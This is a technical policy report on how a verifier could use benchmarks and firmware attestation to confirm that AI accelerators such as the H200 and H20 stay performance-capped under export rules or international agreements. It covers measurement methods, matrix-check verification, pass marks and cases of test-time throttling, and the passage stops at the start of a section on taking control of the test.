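# Benchmarks and firmware attestation as proof that an AI chip stays downgraded

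## What is a downgraded AI chip, and what must a verifier find out?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, together with its memory and its links to other chips. A downgraded chip runs below what its silicon could do because somebody has capped its arithmetic rate, its memory or its connections to other chips. The US chip designer Nvidia, for example, has made slower versions of its products for China to stay under the limits in US export rules. A cap could also go on chips already in use. Two rival states that wanted to hold back the training of very capable AI systems could each agree to slow down the chips they own and keep them for other purposes.

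The verifier is the party that checks whether the chips are as slow as their owner claims. It might be an inspectorate, a rival state or a testing laboratory. The host is the party that holds and runs the chips, and it might want to evade the cap. The verifier can run a benchmark, which times the chip on a piece of work of known size. It can also request an attestation, which is a signed report from the chip of its identity, firmware and settings. Engineers routinely use benchmarks to compare products and attestation to check that nobody has tampered with a machine, but nobody designed either method for a host who wants the chip to look slower than it is.

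### The parts that set a chip's speed

An AI chip does its arithmetic on the logic die, a piece of silicon with many small units that multiply and add. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to it in the same package and hold the model and the data in use. The H100 and the H200, two accelerators from Nvidia's Hopper generation, have the same logic die but different memory. The H100 has five stacks, and the H200 has six of a more advanced type, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

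Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, which Nvidia gives as 4.8 terabytes a second for the H200. Interconnect bandwidth is the total rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips and with the server. The H200 has 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's own chip-to-chip link, and another 128 over the ordinary connection to the server. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, defines both quantities in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under these definitions, if an exporter leaves any traffic with memory chips out of the interconnect figure, it must include that traffic in the memory figure.

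Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads at start-up and that sets its clocks, memory and links. Fuses are one-time programmable bits in the silicon, which manufacturers use to store keys and switch off features. A performance cap can sit in the firmware, the fuses or the design of the die itself, and the chip may look equally slow from outside in each case. However, someone may be able to remove a firmware cap by replacing the firmware (reflashing), whereas a blown fuse is supposed to be permanent.

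### Scoring the arithmetic

US export law scores a chip's arithmetic with one number, total processing performance or TPP. The formula, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could perform each second at its theoretical peak. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets count that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the datasheet figure. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and if a chip handles several sizes, the highest TPP counts. The Bureau assumes the highest rate that the manufacturer advertises, which is normally higher than the rate measured in a test.

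Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H200. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a matrix. The Bureau counts only dense matrices, which halves the rate to 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia cut down for China. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400, one of the thresholds in the 2023 rule.

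| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

The controls also set a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is controlled if its density reaches 3.2. A chip with the H20's TPP needs a die larger than 740 square millimetres to stay below that threshold, and idle parts of the die count towards its area. The rule therefore gives a designer some reason to keep a big die and leave much of it idle. This is the most worrying kind of chip for a verifier, because the hardware that could provide the missing speed may still be there.

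The H20's performance cap is hard to locate from published figures. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* compares the chip with the top H100 configuration, and the 28% comes from a single synthetic test. Fewer cores explain only part of the cut in matrix arithmetic. The H20 has 59% of the H100's cores but does 15% of its matrix arithmetic, or about a quarter as much per core. Its ordinary 32-bit rate is 44 trillion operations per second, compared with the H100's 67 trillion. That drop is roughly in line with the core count, so an extra limit seems to apply to the matrix units alone. This limit could be in the design, the fuses or the firmware.

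### Why one number is not enough

The H20 has 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed and 83% of its memory bandwidth. Its memory bandwidth is also higher than the H100's, which Nvidia lists as 3.35 terabytes a second. How much the cap slows the chip depends on the workload.

A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about two operations per parameter. The H200 needs 14.6 milliseconds for the reading and, at its peak 8-bit rate, less than a tenth of a millisecond for the arithmetic. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds and about half a millisecond, so the downgraded chip is only about a sixth slower at this job. But operators usually serve many users at once. One reading of the parameters is then enough for all of them, while the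 amount of arithmetic grows with each user. By a rough estimate that ignores the memory each conversation takes up, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 206 on the H200.

*Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that one of the China-specific chips runs language models over 20% faster than the H100. That is close to the H20's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth.

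A training run processes text in large batches, so a chip does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the model's parameters from memory. IFP therefore treats arithmetic as the usual bottleneck in training and memory bandwidth as the usual one in inference, the running of a finished model. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, largely agrees but holds that training needs high memory bandwidth too. Training also spreads over many chips, which must keep exchanging gradients (the corrections to the model's parameters), so slow links between chips delay the run.

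In April 2025 the US government also began to require licences for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. The cap on arithmetic speed had not kept the H20 out of training. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that the Chinese company Tencent installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. An agreement has to set separate ceilings for arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, because one that specifies only "slower chips" gives the verifier no clear task.

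### Why downgrade chips instead of destroying them?

Destruction is much easier to verify, because an inspector who has watched a chip go through a shredder never needs to come back. But the owner loses everything the chip could have done, including work nobody objects to. A cap on arithmetic and links that left memory alone would let a state keep running its existing models, at least for modest numbers of users, while making new ones slower to train. The state would give up less, and might accept a cap more readily because the chips could perhaps be made fast again if the agreement collapsed, though that possibility also makes the cap harder to verify.

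*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H200s at their theoretical 16-bit peak would reach that total in under 12 days, while a thousand chips at the H20's rate would need 78 days. Real clusters run below their peak, so both would take longer, but the ratio is a fair guide. Capping chip performance therefore slows a training run, but a host could make up the difference by using nearly seven times as many chips.

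Proposals for agreements of this kind rely mainly on monitoring what chips do, rather than on downgrading them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the parties locate existing chips, gather them in monitored facilities, track new production and give inspectors continuing physical access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of verification, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, which also concern how chips are used. People have suggested more informally that each side could destroy a share of its chips.

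*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) contains the proposal closest to a cap. It suggests limiting the bandwidth in and out of a group of chips while leaving the chips themselves at full speed. In its example, 128 chips keep fast links to one another, but their connection to the outside is only fast enough for the text of questions and answers, and too slow for training gradients.

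Performance caps would matter even under a scheme that relies on monitoring. Scher and colleagues would prohibit keeping more than 16 "H100-equivalents" in one place outside monitored facilities. If equivalence is based on arithmetic speed, an unmonitored site could hold either 16 H100s or 106 chips capped at the H20's speed, and the larger number is harmless only while the caps hold.

Chipmakers produce export variants simply to earn revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, along with a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders after the licence requirement cut demand. That August, President Trump suggested a version of the newer Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. Tom's Hardware's *Trump may allow Nvidia to ship hobbled current-gen Blackwell AI GPUs* calculated that a B100, a Blackwell model, would still perform 900 trillion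 16-bit operations a second if its performance were halved. That is about nine tenths of the rate of an uncapped H200, so the label "downgraded" alone doesn't show how fast a chip is.

The administration eventually refused the Blackwell variant and opened a route for the H200 without a cap. Since January 2026, the H200 has had to undergo a laboratory test before export. Trade under the licences has been irregular. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) adds that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

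### The three claims

A host that has accepted a cap claims that the chip being checked is capped now, that every declared chip is capped, and that the caps will last.

The claim that a chip is currently capped is a claim about its maximum speed. Measuring how fast a chip runs shows that it can run at least that fast, but a verifier needs to know that it can run no faster. This difference may hardly matter in an export test, where the manufacturer has every reason to show its product working properly, but it is most of the problem when the chip's host would rather it looked slow.

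To check the claim about every declared chip, a verifier facing a hundred thousand accelerators will probably test a sample. It then needs some assurance that the untested chips are the same and that the tested chips are the ones that go back into the racks. Even a small share of exceptions can matter. Suppose a host declares that it has cut all its H200s to the H20's arithmetic rate, but 5% of them still run at full speed. Its total arithmetic rate is then 19% of the original instead of 15%, or 28% more than the agreement allows. Tests of declared chips cannot help find undeclared ones, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate goal.

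The verifier needs to know whether the caps will last for the months or years after it leaves. Even a perfect measurement on the day of the inspection cannot show this. For that, it must have a reason to think that nobody can remove the caps, or that it would find out if somebody did.

### The verifier, the host and the manufacturer

An honest host wants to prove its compliance cheaply and without revealing its models, data or code. A dishonest host wants the same certificate while running its chips faster than the downgrade allows. The verifier wants to catch dishonest hosts without driving away honest ones, who may reasonably suspect it of wanting to learn more than the speed of the chips.

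The manufacturer is the third party. It knows what the silicon could do, usually writes the firmware, and normally controls the keys that attestation depends on. In the export case, Nvidia must obey US law but also wants to sell to the Chinese host. Its H20 is 32 points under a threshold, as one would expect from a company that follows the letter of a rule and gives up no more performance than it must.

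In an agreement between the United States and China, the manufacturer may well be on the host's side. American data centres run on American accelerators, so a Chinese inspector would have to rely on Nvidia's account of what an Nvidia chip can do. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre full of Huawei's Ascend chips would be in the same position, because the firmware, published specifications and signing keys could all come from a company that answers to the government under inspection. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for any check that relies on features inside the chip. If the Chinese data centre uses Nvidia chips instead, the American verifier has a cooperative manufacturer, but the Chinese host has to wonder what else that manufacturer built into them.

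Scher and Thiergart expect well-resourced states to attempt evasion, and Baker and colleagues ask for verification methods that work even against states determined to conceal a violation. For a downgraded chip, such an opponent would be a host with its own chip engineers and laboratories. It would have the chip in its own buildings for years and could open, alter or swap it between inspectors' visits. A commercial buyer would seldom make that effort, but a state might if it thought its security depended on the arithmetic performance that the downgrade removed.

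## How are arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth and link throughput measured?

A benchmark measures a rate by dividing the size of a job by the time the chip takes to finish it. Arithmetic, memory and links each need their own test, because a job that used all three at once would give a single rate without showing which of them limited it. These tests show a chip's full speed only if its host lets it run freely, so a host can defeat all of them by slowing the chip on purpose.

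### Arithmetic rate

The usual arithmetic test is one large matrix multiplication. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models, so the test resembles the work that a cap is meant to slow.

Suppose matrix A has m rows and k columns, B has k rows and n columns, and C is their product. C has m × n entries. Each entry takes k multiplications and about k additions, which makes 2mnk operations in all. If the chip needs t seconds, then

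arithmetic rate = 2mnk / t

Multiplying two square matrices with 16,384 rows takes 2 × 16,384³, or about 8.8 trillion, operations. An H200 running at its dense 16-bit peak of 989.5 trillion operations a second would finish in 8.9 milliseconds, while a chip capped at the H20's 148 trillion would take 59 milliseconds.

The matrices have to be large. At this size, A, B and C take up 1.6 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, which the H200's memory can move in about a third of a millisecond, so arithmetic accounts for nearly all of the time. Multiplying two 256-row matrices takes only 34 million operations. The H200 could do those in 0.03 microseconds, but starting the job takes much longer, so the calculated rate would be far too low.

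The tester fills A and B with random numbers, copies them into the chip's memory and runs the multiplication a few times before timing it, so that the software has loaded and the clock has settled. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, averaged 100 timed runs after 10 warm-up runs. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ClusterBench*, ran each test for at least 10 minutes, because a computing centre wants to know what speed its chips can sustain. A verifier wants to know the highest speed a chip can reach, which may come in the first seconds, before the chip heats up, so it should look at short runs as well as long ones.

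Engineers normally read the time from the chip or its server, both of which belong to the host. In Monfared and colleagues' scheme, the verifier starts its own clock when it sends the job, stops it when the answer arrives and subtracts an allowance for the network. A few milliseconds of network delay would distort a measurement of 8.9 milliseconds, but the verifier can ask for a thousand multiplications in a row, which would take an H200 at its peak about 9 seconds and the capped chip about a minute.

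The result also depends on the software. Ujeniya and colleagues use the manufacturer's tuned code because portable code reaches only part of a chip's peak. Even good libraries can differ a lot. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) got less than a third of the advertised 4-bit rate from a B300, a Blackwell chip, with one Nvidia library and about half with another. A verifier using only the first library would have badly underestimated the chip.

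### Checking that the product is correct

A chip that returned an unfinished or wrong matrix would look faster than it is. The verifier can test the answer with Freivalds' check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole multiplication, for which the verifier would need a fast accelerator of its own.

The verifier picks a random vector r, a column of n numbers. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is the product of A and B, then A(Br) and Cr are equal. For 16,384-row matrices, these three matrix-vector multiplications take about 1.6 billion operations, roughly 5,500 times fewer than the original multiplication. The saving grows with the size of the matrices because the multiplication needs on the order of n³ operations and the check only n² (*Maverick*, 2026).

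A wrong product can pass a single round of the check by luck, but at most half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the argument for vectors r of zeros and ones. Let D = AB − C be the error matrix. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. If the rest of r is fixed, switching its jth number from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr by exactly the non-zero amount in D. That entry can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error. Five independent rounds, the number that Monfared and colleagues use, would miss at most one wrong product in 32, and twenty rounds fewer than one in a million.

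These odds hold only if the host doesn't know r in advance. Otherwise, it could prepare a wrong matrix that passes. The protocol in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the claimed product before drawing the secret vectors.

Accelerators mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so rounding makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when the chip has done everything right. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) handles this by measuring the usual discrepancy on the chip itself and accepting anything up to three times as large. In its test on Blackwell hardware, a corrupted product had a discrepancy of about 0.0020, against a limit of 0.0006. An 8-bit product also failed the limit for higher precision. Without that limit, a chip could multiply faster in 8 bits and get credit for 16-bit work. Because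 of the tolerance, a very small error in a single entry can go undetected.

The check adds little arithmetic but proportionally more memory traffic, because every vector requires a pass through A, B and C, and large matrices do not fit in the chip's cache, a small, fast memory on the die. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) tested ten vectors one after another, and the check added 3 to 12% to the time taken to multiply matrices with 16,384 or more rows. Processing the vectors together made the check six to seven times faster on an H100.

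When verifying a performance cap, Freivalds' check catches only one kind of error, a measured speed that is too high because the chip skipped work. It can't show whether the chip could have finished sooner, because a slow chip can still return a correct product.

### Memory bandwidth and capacity

To measure memory bandwidth, a tester needs a job that moves a lot of data and does hardly any arithmetic. Ujeniya and colleagues use the Schönauer triad, which computes a[i] = b[i] + c[i] × d[i] for every position i in four long arrays. For each position, the chip reads three numbers, writes one and does only two operations. With arrays of 10 gigabytes each, one pass moves 40 gigabytes. That takes 8.3 milliseconds at the H200's 4.8 terabytes a second and 10 milliseconds at the H20's 4.0.

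The arrays used to measure memory bandwidth must be much larger than the chip's cache. The H100's cache holds 50 megabytes, according to *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), and a chip can reread that much data without using its main memory. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) tested a graphics card with a specified bandwidth of 456 gigabytes a second and measured average writing rates of 631 gigabytes a second, because some of the arrays fitted in the cache. When the sizes ran in sequence, the card was still warming up during part of the series, and the apparent rate was about half as high as when the experimenters shuffled the order and ran warm-up jobs first.

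To measure capacity, the tester fills the memory with random data and then reads it all back. The data should be random because a chip or its software could compress a regular pattern. Reading should start only after all the writing has finished, because otherwise a chip with too little memory could pass by overwriting each block with the next.

A server can also hold part of the data in its own memory for the chip to fetch. This can be detected by timing, because the connection to the server is much slower than the chip's own memory. Monfared and colleagues placed 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and made it compute a hash, a short digest, that depended on unpredictable pieces of the data. The chip took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory, and the two sets of timings did not overlap.

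That experiment was designed to show that a chip has at least a certain amount of memory, whereas a verifier of a memory cap needs to check that the chip has no more than the cap allows. The verifier can try to store more than that and see whether the attempt fails, but the failure message comes from driver software on the host's machine, so it is weaker evidence than a successful write would be.

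### Link throughput

The simplest link test copies a large block of data from one chip to another and divides the block's size by the time taken. The H200's NVLink rate of 900 gigabytes a second is the total for both directions, so a one-way copy can reach at most 450. Comparing that result with 900 would wrongly suggest that the link ran at half speed. Measuring the full rate requires copying in both directions at once. The tester repeats the test for every pair of chips and for the connection between each chip and its server.

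Tests on pairs of chips can miss a limit that appears only when many chips communicate at once, such as a limit in the switch that joins them. Ujeniya and colleagues therefore use an all-to-all exchange, in which every chip in a server sends a share of its data to every other chip, so all the links are busy at the same time. The blocks should again be large, because the time to deliver a small message is mostly start-up delay.

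Links inside a server give steadier results than the network between servers. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Harvard, timed the operation that H200s use to add up their gradients during training. Within one server, the time was almost constant for large messages. Across eight servers, the slowest operations took up to ten times the average, and *PRISM* lists congestion among the plausible causes. A verifier can therefore check a cap on NVLink with a few runs, but checking a cap on the connections between servers takes many runs at quiet times, the fastest of which is the one to compare with the cap. This affects proposals to leave chips at full speed and restrict only the traffic in and out of a group, although such a limit might be so far below ordinary network speeds that the variation hardly matters.

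### Why measured rates fall below the specification

The peak arithmetic rate on a datasheet is the number of cores times the operations each core can do per clock cycle times the number of cycles per second. The first two factors are fixed in a given chip, but the chip lowers its clock speed to stay within its power and temperature limits, and matrix multiplication is about the most demanding job it can run.

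Power often limits a chip's clock speed. Ujeniya and colleagues tested 384 water-cooled H100s, which reached their 700-watt limit during matrix multiplication and reduced their clocks. The memory shares this power budget, so chips whose memory drew more power had less left for arithmetic and ran slower. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a similar effect on a B300. As the test multiplications grew very large, the chip reached its power limit, and its clock and arithmetic rate fell together, while the amount of arithmetic per clock cycle stayed nearly the same.

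The measured arithmetic rate also depends on the numbers in the matrices, so the B300 experimenters drew the inputs for every version of one test from the same random distribution. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) offers an explanation. Random inputs make more bits flip from one cycle to the next, and each flip uses energy, so a chip at its power limit can run faster on numbers that cause fewer flips. A verifier who wants to measure the maximum rate should therefore not rely on random matrices alone but also try such inputs, though a matrix made up mostly of zeros is poor proof that the chip has done any work.

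Heat affects speed most in air-cooled chips. Ujeniya and colleagues tested air-cooled A100s (the generation before Hopper) and found that hotter chips were slower. They found no such relation among the water-cooled H100s, which stayed near 53 degrees.

Ordinary software settings can have a larger effect than any of this. Nvidia's profiling tool Nsight Compute fixes the clock during measurements to make them comparable. On a GB200, another Blackwell product, *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that the tool held the clock at 1.094 gigahertz instead of 2.062, and that the same jobs took more than 1.8 times as long. A verifier has to record the clock during every test, or it may mistake an ordinary setting for a cap.

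Published measurements can fall well below the datasheet peak. Mazumder and colleagues tested three Blackwell chips and reached at least three quarters of peak for 64-bit multiplication and at least half in 8-bit formats. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran report 96 to 99% of peak for a B200, but their figures should be treated with caution. They also list about 1,515 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H200, which can't be a dense rate at the advertised clock because it is about 1.5 times the chip's dense peak. An inspection report should include the code, matrix sizes and counting rule with the result, so that others can find such errors.

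### Differences between chips and the pass mark

Two chips of the same model, running the same code, do not run at exactly the same speed. *GEM* (2026) attributes this to each chip's position and cooling in the server and to small manufacturing differences, which affect the clock speed a chip can reach and the current it leaks. In its measurements, the fastest and slowest chips were always the same ones. Repeating a test therefore reduces random noise but not the differences between chips.

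The size of the differences depends on the site. In the tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, matrix multiplication varied by less than 5% across 304 A100s over several months. Golden and colleagues tested more than 20,000 chips of four Nvidia models in production data centres and found variation of 1.6% to 14%, depending on the hardware and the site. A thousand repetitions on a single typical chip varied by 1% to 6.5%. Earlier work on five clusters, summarised in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), found that whole applications varied by 8% on average and that a few chips took up to 1.5 times as long as the median.

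Memory bandwidth varies much less than arithmetic rate. Ujeniya and colleagues measured less than 0.05% variation across 160 A100s and found similar stability on the H100 and H200. The triad benchmark keeps the chip below its power limit, so power throttling does not lower the clock.

The pass mark for a capped chip should come from measurements of other chips that the verifier knows are capped correctly, because the datasheet is a poor guide. Suppose correctly capped chips have a peak of 148 trillion operations a second and achieve 70% of it, or about 104 trillion. At the same 70%, a chip with a peak of 200 trillion would achieve 140 trillion, and it would pass if the mark were a maximum of 148 trillion.

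A false alarm occurs when a correctly capped chip measures above the mark. How often this happens depends on the variation between chips. The 5% figure from Ujeniya and colleagues is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the results follow a bell curve, that spread is 3.3 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 1.5%. With a mark three standard deviations (4.6%) above the average, about 135 of every 100,000 correctly capped chips would fail. A mark at four standard deviations (6.1%) would reduce that to about 3, and would still catch a chip running 10% above the cap 99 times out of 100.

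By the same calculation, at a site with 14% variation, one standard deviation is about 4.3%, and a threshold with the same false-alarm rate is 17% above the average. More than nine in ten chips running 10% over the cap would pass. Better cooling and a standard test set-up would therefore help the verifier more than repeating the test further. The verifier could also remove much of the variation by dividing each result by the clock speed during the test, provided it could trust the host's clock readings.

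Real results may not follow a bell curve, especially at the extremes. Computing centres mostly worry about unusually slow chips. Slow chips cause no false alarms here, but slowness can hide excess performance. A chip with part of its cap missing may look normal if it sits somewhere hot and the heat slows it down.

None of this makes it hard to recognise an uncapped chip, as long as the host lets it run freely. Golden and colleagues found that the average clock speeds of 286,212 fully occupied H100s ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz. Even if an uncapped chip's arithmetic rate fell in proportion to its clock speed, to a little under half its peak, it would still be about three times the H20's. Variation between chips is a problem only when trying to detect a chip that slightly exceeds its cap.

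### Every number format and every instruction

A chip has a different arithmetic rate for each number format, and sometimes for each instruction within a format, so a single test can be misleading. One example is the Nvidia CMP 170HX, a card released in 2021 for cryptocurrency mining. It uses the same silicon design as the A100, which then cost far more, and Nvidia restricted the CMP card so that buyers would not use it for other work.

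*All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review of the CMP 170HX, measured the card's rates as sold, before anybody had restored its missing speed. The TechPowerUp database entry *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB* lists theoretical rates, calculated from the number of cores and the clock speed.

| Test | Listed by TechPowerUp | Measured in the review |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, fused multiply-add | 12.63 trillion operations/s | 0.39 trillion |
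| 32-bit, separate multiplications and additions | not listed | 6.25 trillion |
| 16-bit | 50.53 trillion | 42 trillion |
| 64-bit, fused multiply-add | 6.32 trillion | 0.18 trillion |
| Integer | not listed | 12.5 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,490 GB/s | 1,355 GB/s |
| Link to the server | PCIe 4.0, 4 lanes (about 7.9 GB/s) | 0.85 GB/s |

A fused multiply-add does a multiplication and an addition in one instruction. Almost every arithmetic benchmark and most scientific software rely on it. The card does it in 32-bit arithmetic at 0.39 trillion operations a second, almost exactly one thirty-second of the theoretical rate. Such a round ratio suggests a deliberate limit on that instruction.

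Separate multiplications and additions seem to be unrestricted. The card has 4,480 cores running at 1.41 gigahertz, so one operation per core per cycle gives 6.32 trillion operations a second, and the review measured nearly that. This is half the listed 12.63 trillion only because a fused instruction counts as two operations.

A verifier that ran only the standard 32-bit test would have concluded that the card was slower than an ordinary desktop processor. But the reviewer found that it ran a fluid simulation at 7,681 million cell updates a second without fused instructions, or 90% of the A100's speed. With fused instructions, it ran at 2,276 million. The simulation's speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which Nvidia had hardly reduced.

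The error would carry over into the export score (TPP). Multiplying the 32-bit fused rate by 32 bits gives a TPP of about 13, while multiplying the measured 16-bit rate by 16 bits gives about 670. Even 670 may be too low, because the reviewer tested the card's matrix units in only one mode, which gave no speedup.

The card also drew only about 60 of its permitted 250 watts in a standard stress test. A chip with a deep cap on its arithmetic may therefore never reach its power limit, so its results should vary less than those of a chip at full speed. That would allow a tighter pass mark than one based on the A100 and H100 figures.

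Current accelerators have more formats to test. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured the B200 in nine, including 8-bit integers and floating-point numbers from 64-bit down to 4-bit. Within one format, the measured rate can also depend on which instruction the test uses. On the Blackwell chips that Mazumder and colleagues used, the plain instruction multiplies 4-bit numbers only as fast as 8-bit ones, which is half the chip's full 4-bit rate. The chip reaches the full rate with another instruction that also applies a scale factor to each block of numbers.

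A chip with a low rate in one number format can still work fast at that precision by using another format. Nvidia has reduced the B300's rates for 64-bit numbers and 8-bit integers, the latter to 167 trillion operations a second. Mazumder and colleagues nevertheless multiplied 64-bit matrices on it up to 83 times faster than the chip's own 64-bit circuits can. They turned each matrix into whole numbers, took the remainders after division by a set of small moduli, and multiplied the matrices of remainders in a short format. They then used the Chinese remainder theorem to recover the full product. With 4-bit numbers, this took 59 multiplications in place of one but was still much faster. A cap on 64-bit arithmetic alone would therefore do little to limit such a chip.

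The verifier therefore has to run every format on both the matrix units and the ordinary cores, with fused and separate instructions and with each variant the chip offers, and take the highest score. Fifty combinations at ten seconds each would take less than nine minutes per chip. But the verifier can test only the instructions it knows about, and for most chips the manufacturer supplies the list of instructions.

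## Why does a slow test result not prove that a chip is slow?

A benchmark shows only that a chip can run at least as fast as it did in the test. Let C be the highest rate the chip can reach on a given task, and r the rate the verifier measures, so r ≤ C. If r is above the pass mark, some or all of the cap is missing. If r is below the mark, C could still be above it.

The chip in the earlier example, correctly capped at the H20's peak, achieved about 104 trillion operations a second. An uncapped H200 that achieved 70% of its own peak would reach 693 trillion, but if slowed to 15% of that speed, it would also reach 104 trillion. Both chips would pass Freivalds' check, and repeating the test a thousand times would not distinguish them if the second chip was slow every time.

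To put an upper limit on the chip's maximum speed C, the verifier has to know how hard the chip was working. If the chip ran at a share u of its maximum, the test result is r = uC, so C = r / u. If the verifier could show that u was at least 0.9, a result of 104 trillion would mean that C is at most 116 trillion. If the verifier knows nothing about u, the result sets no upper limit on C.

The assumption that u is close to 1 is rarely stated for benchmarks, because their users normally want a high score. Research on timing tests also mostly focuses on confirming that a chip is fast enough. For instance, the decision rule of Monfared and colleagues accepts a chip if its rate is at least some minimum, which suits a verifier that wants to know whether the chip is busy with its assigned task.

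### Products that behaved differently under test

A chip can be run slowly during a test and faster afterwards, which is called test-time throttling. The host could change the chip's settings before an inspection. The driver, the software on the server that passes work to the chip, could detect a benchmark and slow the chip down. Firmware could do the same inside the chip, hidden from the server's operating system.

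Nvidia has sold graphics cards that slowed down for particular programs, for ordinary commercial reasons. Smith (2010), in *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580*, found that the card throttled itself in FurMark and OCCT, two stress tests that draw unusually high power. Other programs with a similar power draw ran at full speed, so Smith concluded that software was triggering the slowdown. The driver still reported full voltage and clock speed, and the only sign of throttling was that the program ran too slowly. A verifier therefore could not have used this card's clock readings as proof that it was running at full effort.

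A driver can also detect a type of work without using the program's name. Nvidia designed the driver for a later card, the RTX 3060, to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. Large matrix multiplications are at least as distinctive as mining, though a driver that slowed all of them would also slow the host's own AI work.

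Some phones have cheated in the opposite direction, by running faster during benchmarks. *UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks* (Frumusanu, 2018) describes Huawei firmware that limited power to about 4 to 4.5 watts in 3D graphics but exempted a list of known benchmarks. UL, which owns the 3DMark benchmark, compared its public app with a private version containing identical tests. The phones scored up to 47% higher on the public app, which showed that their firmware was detecting it by name.

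In the best-known case, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software inferred that a test was under way from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

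DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery to researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, who raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions on the road. The first affected models dated from 2009. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and the EPA then began screening for such software.

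Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions during tests but not afterwards, much as a chip could be throttled only while it is tested. Outside researchers could obtain the cars and measure their exhaust, whereas accelerators stay in the host's buildings and nothing that comes out of them shows their arithmetic rate. A cap also applies to what a chip could do, while emissions limits apply to what a car does. Clean driving on ordinary roads is therefore good evidence of compliance, but a chip that is slow in everyday use may still be able to run at full speed.

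### Taking control of the test

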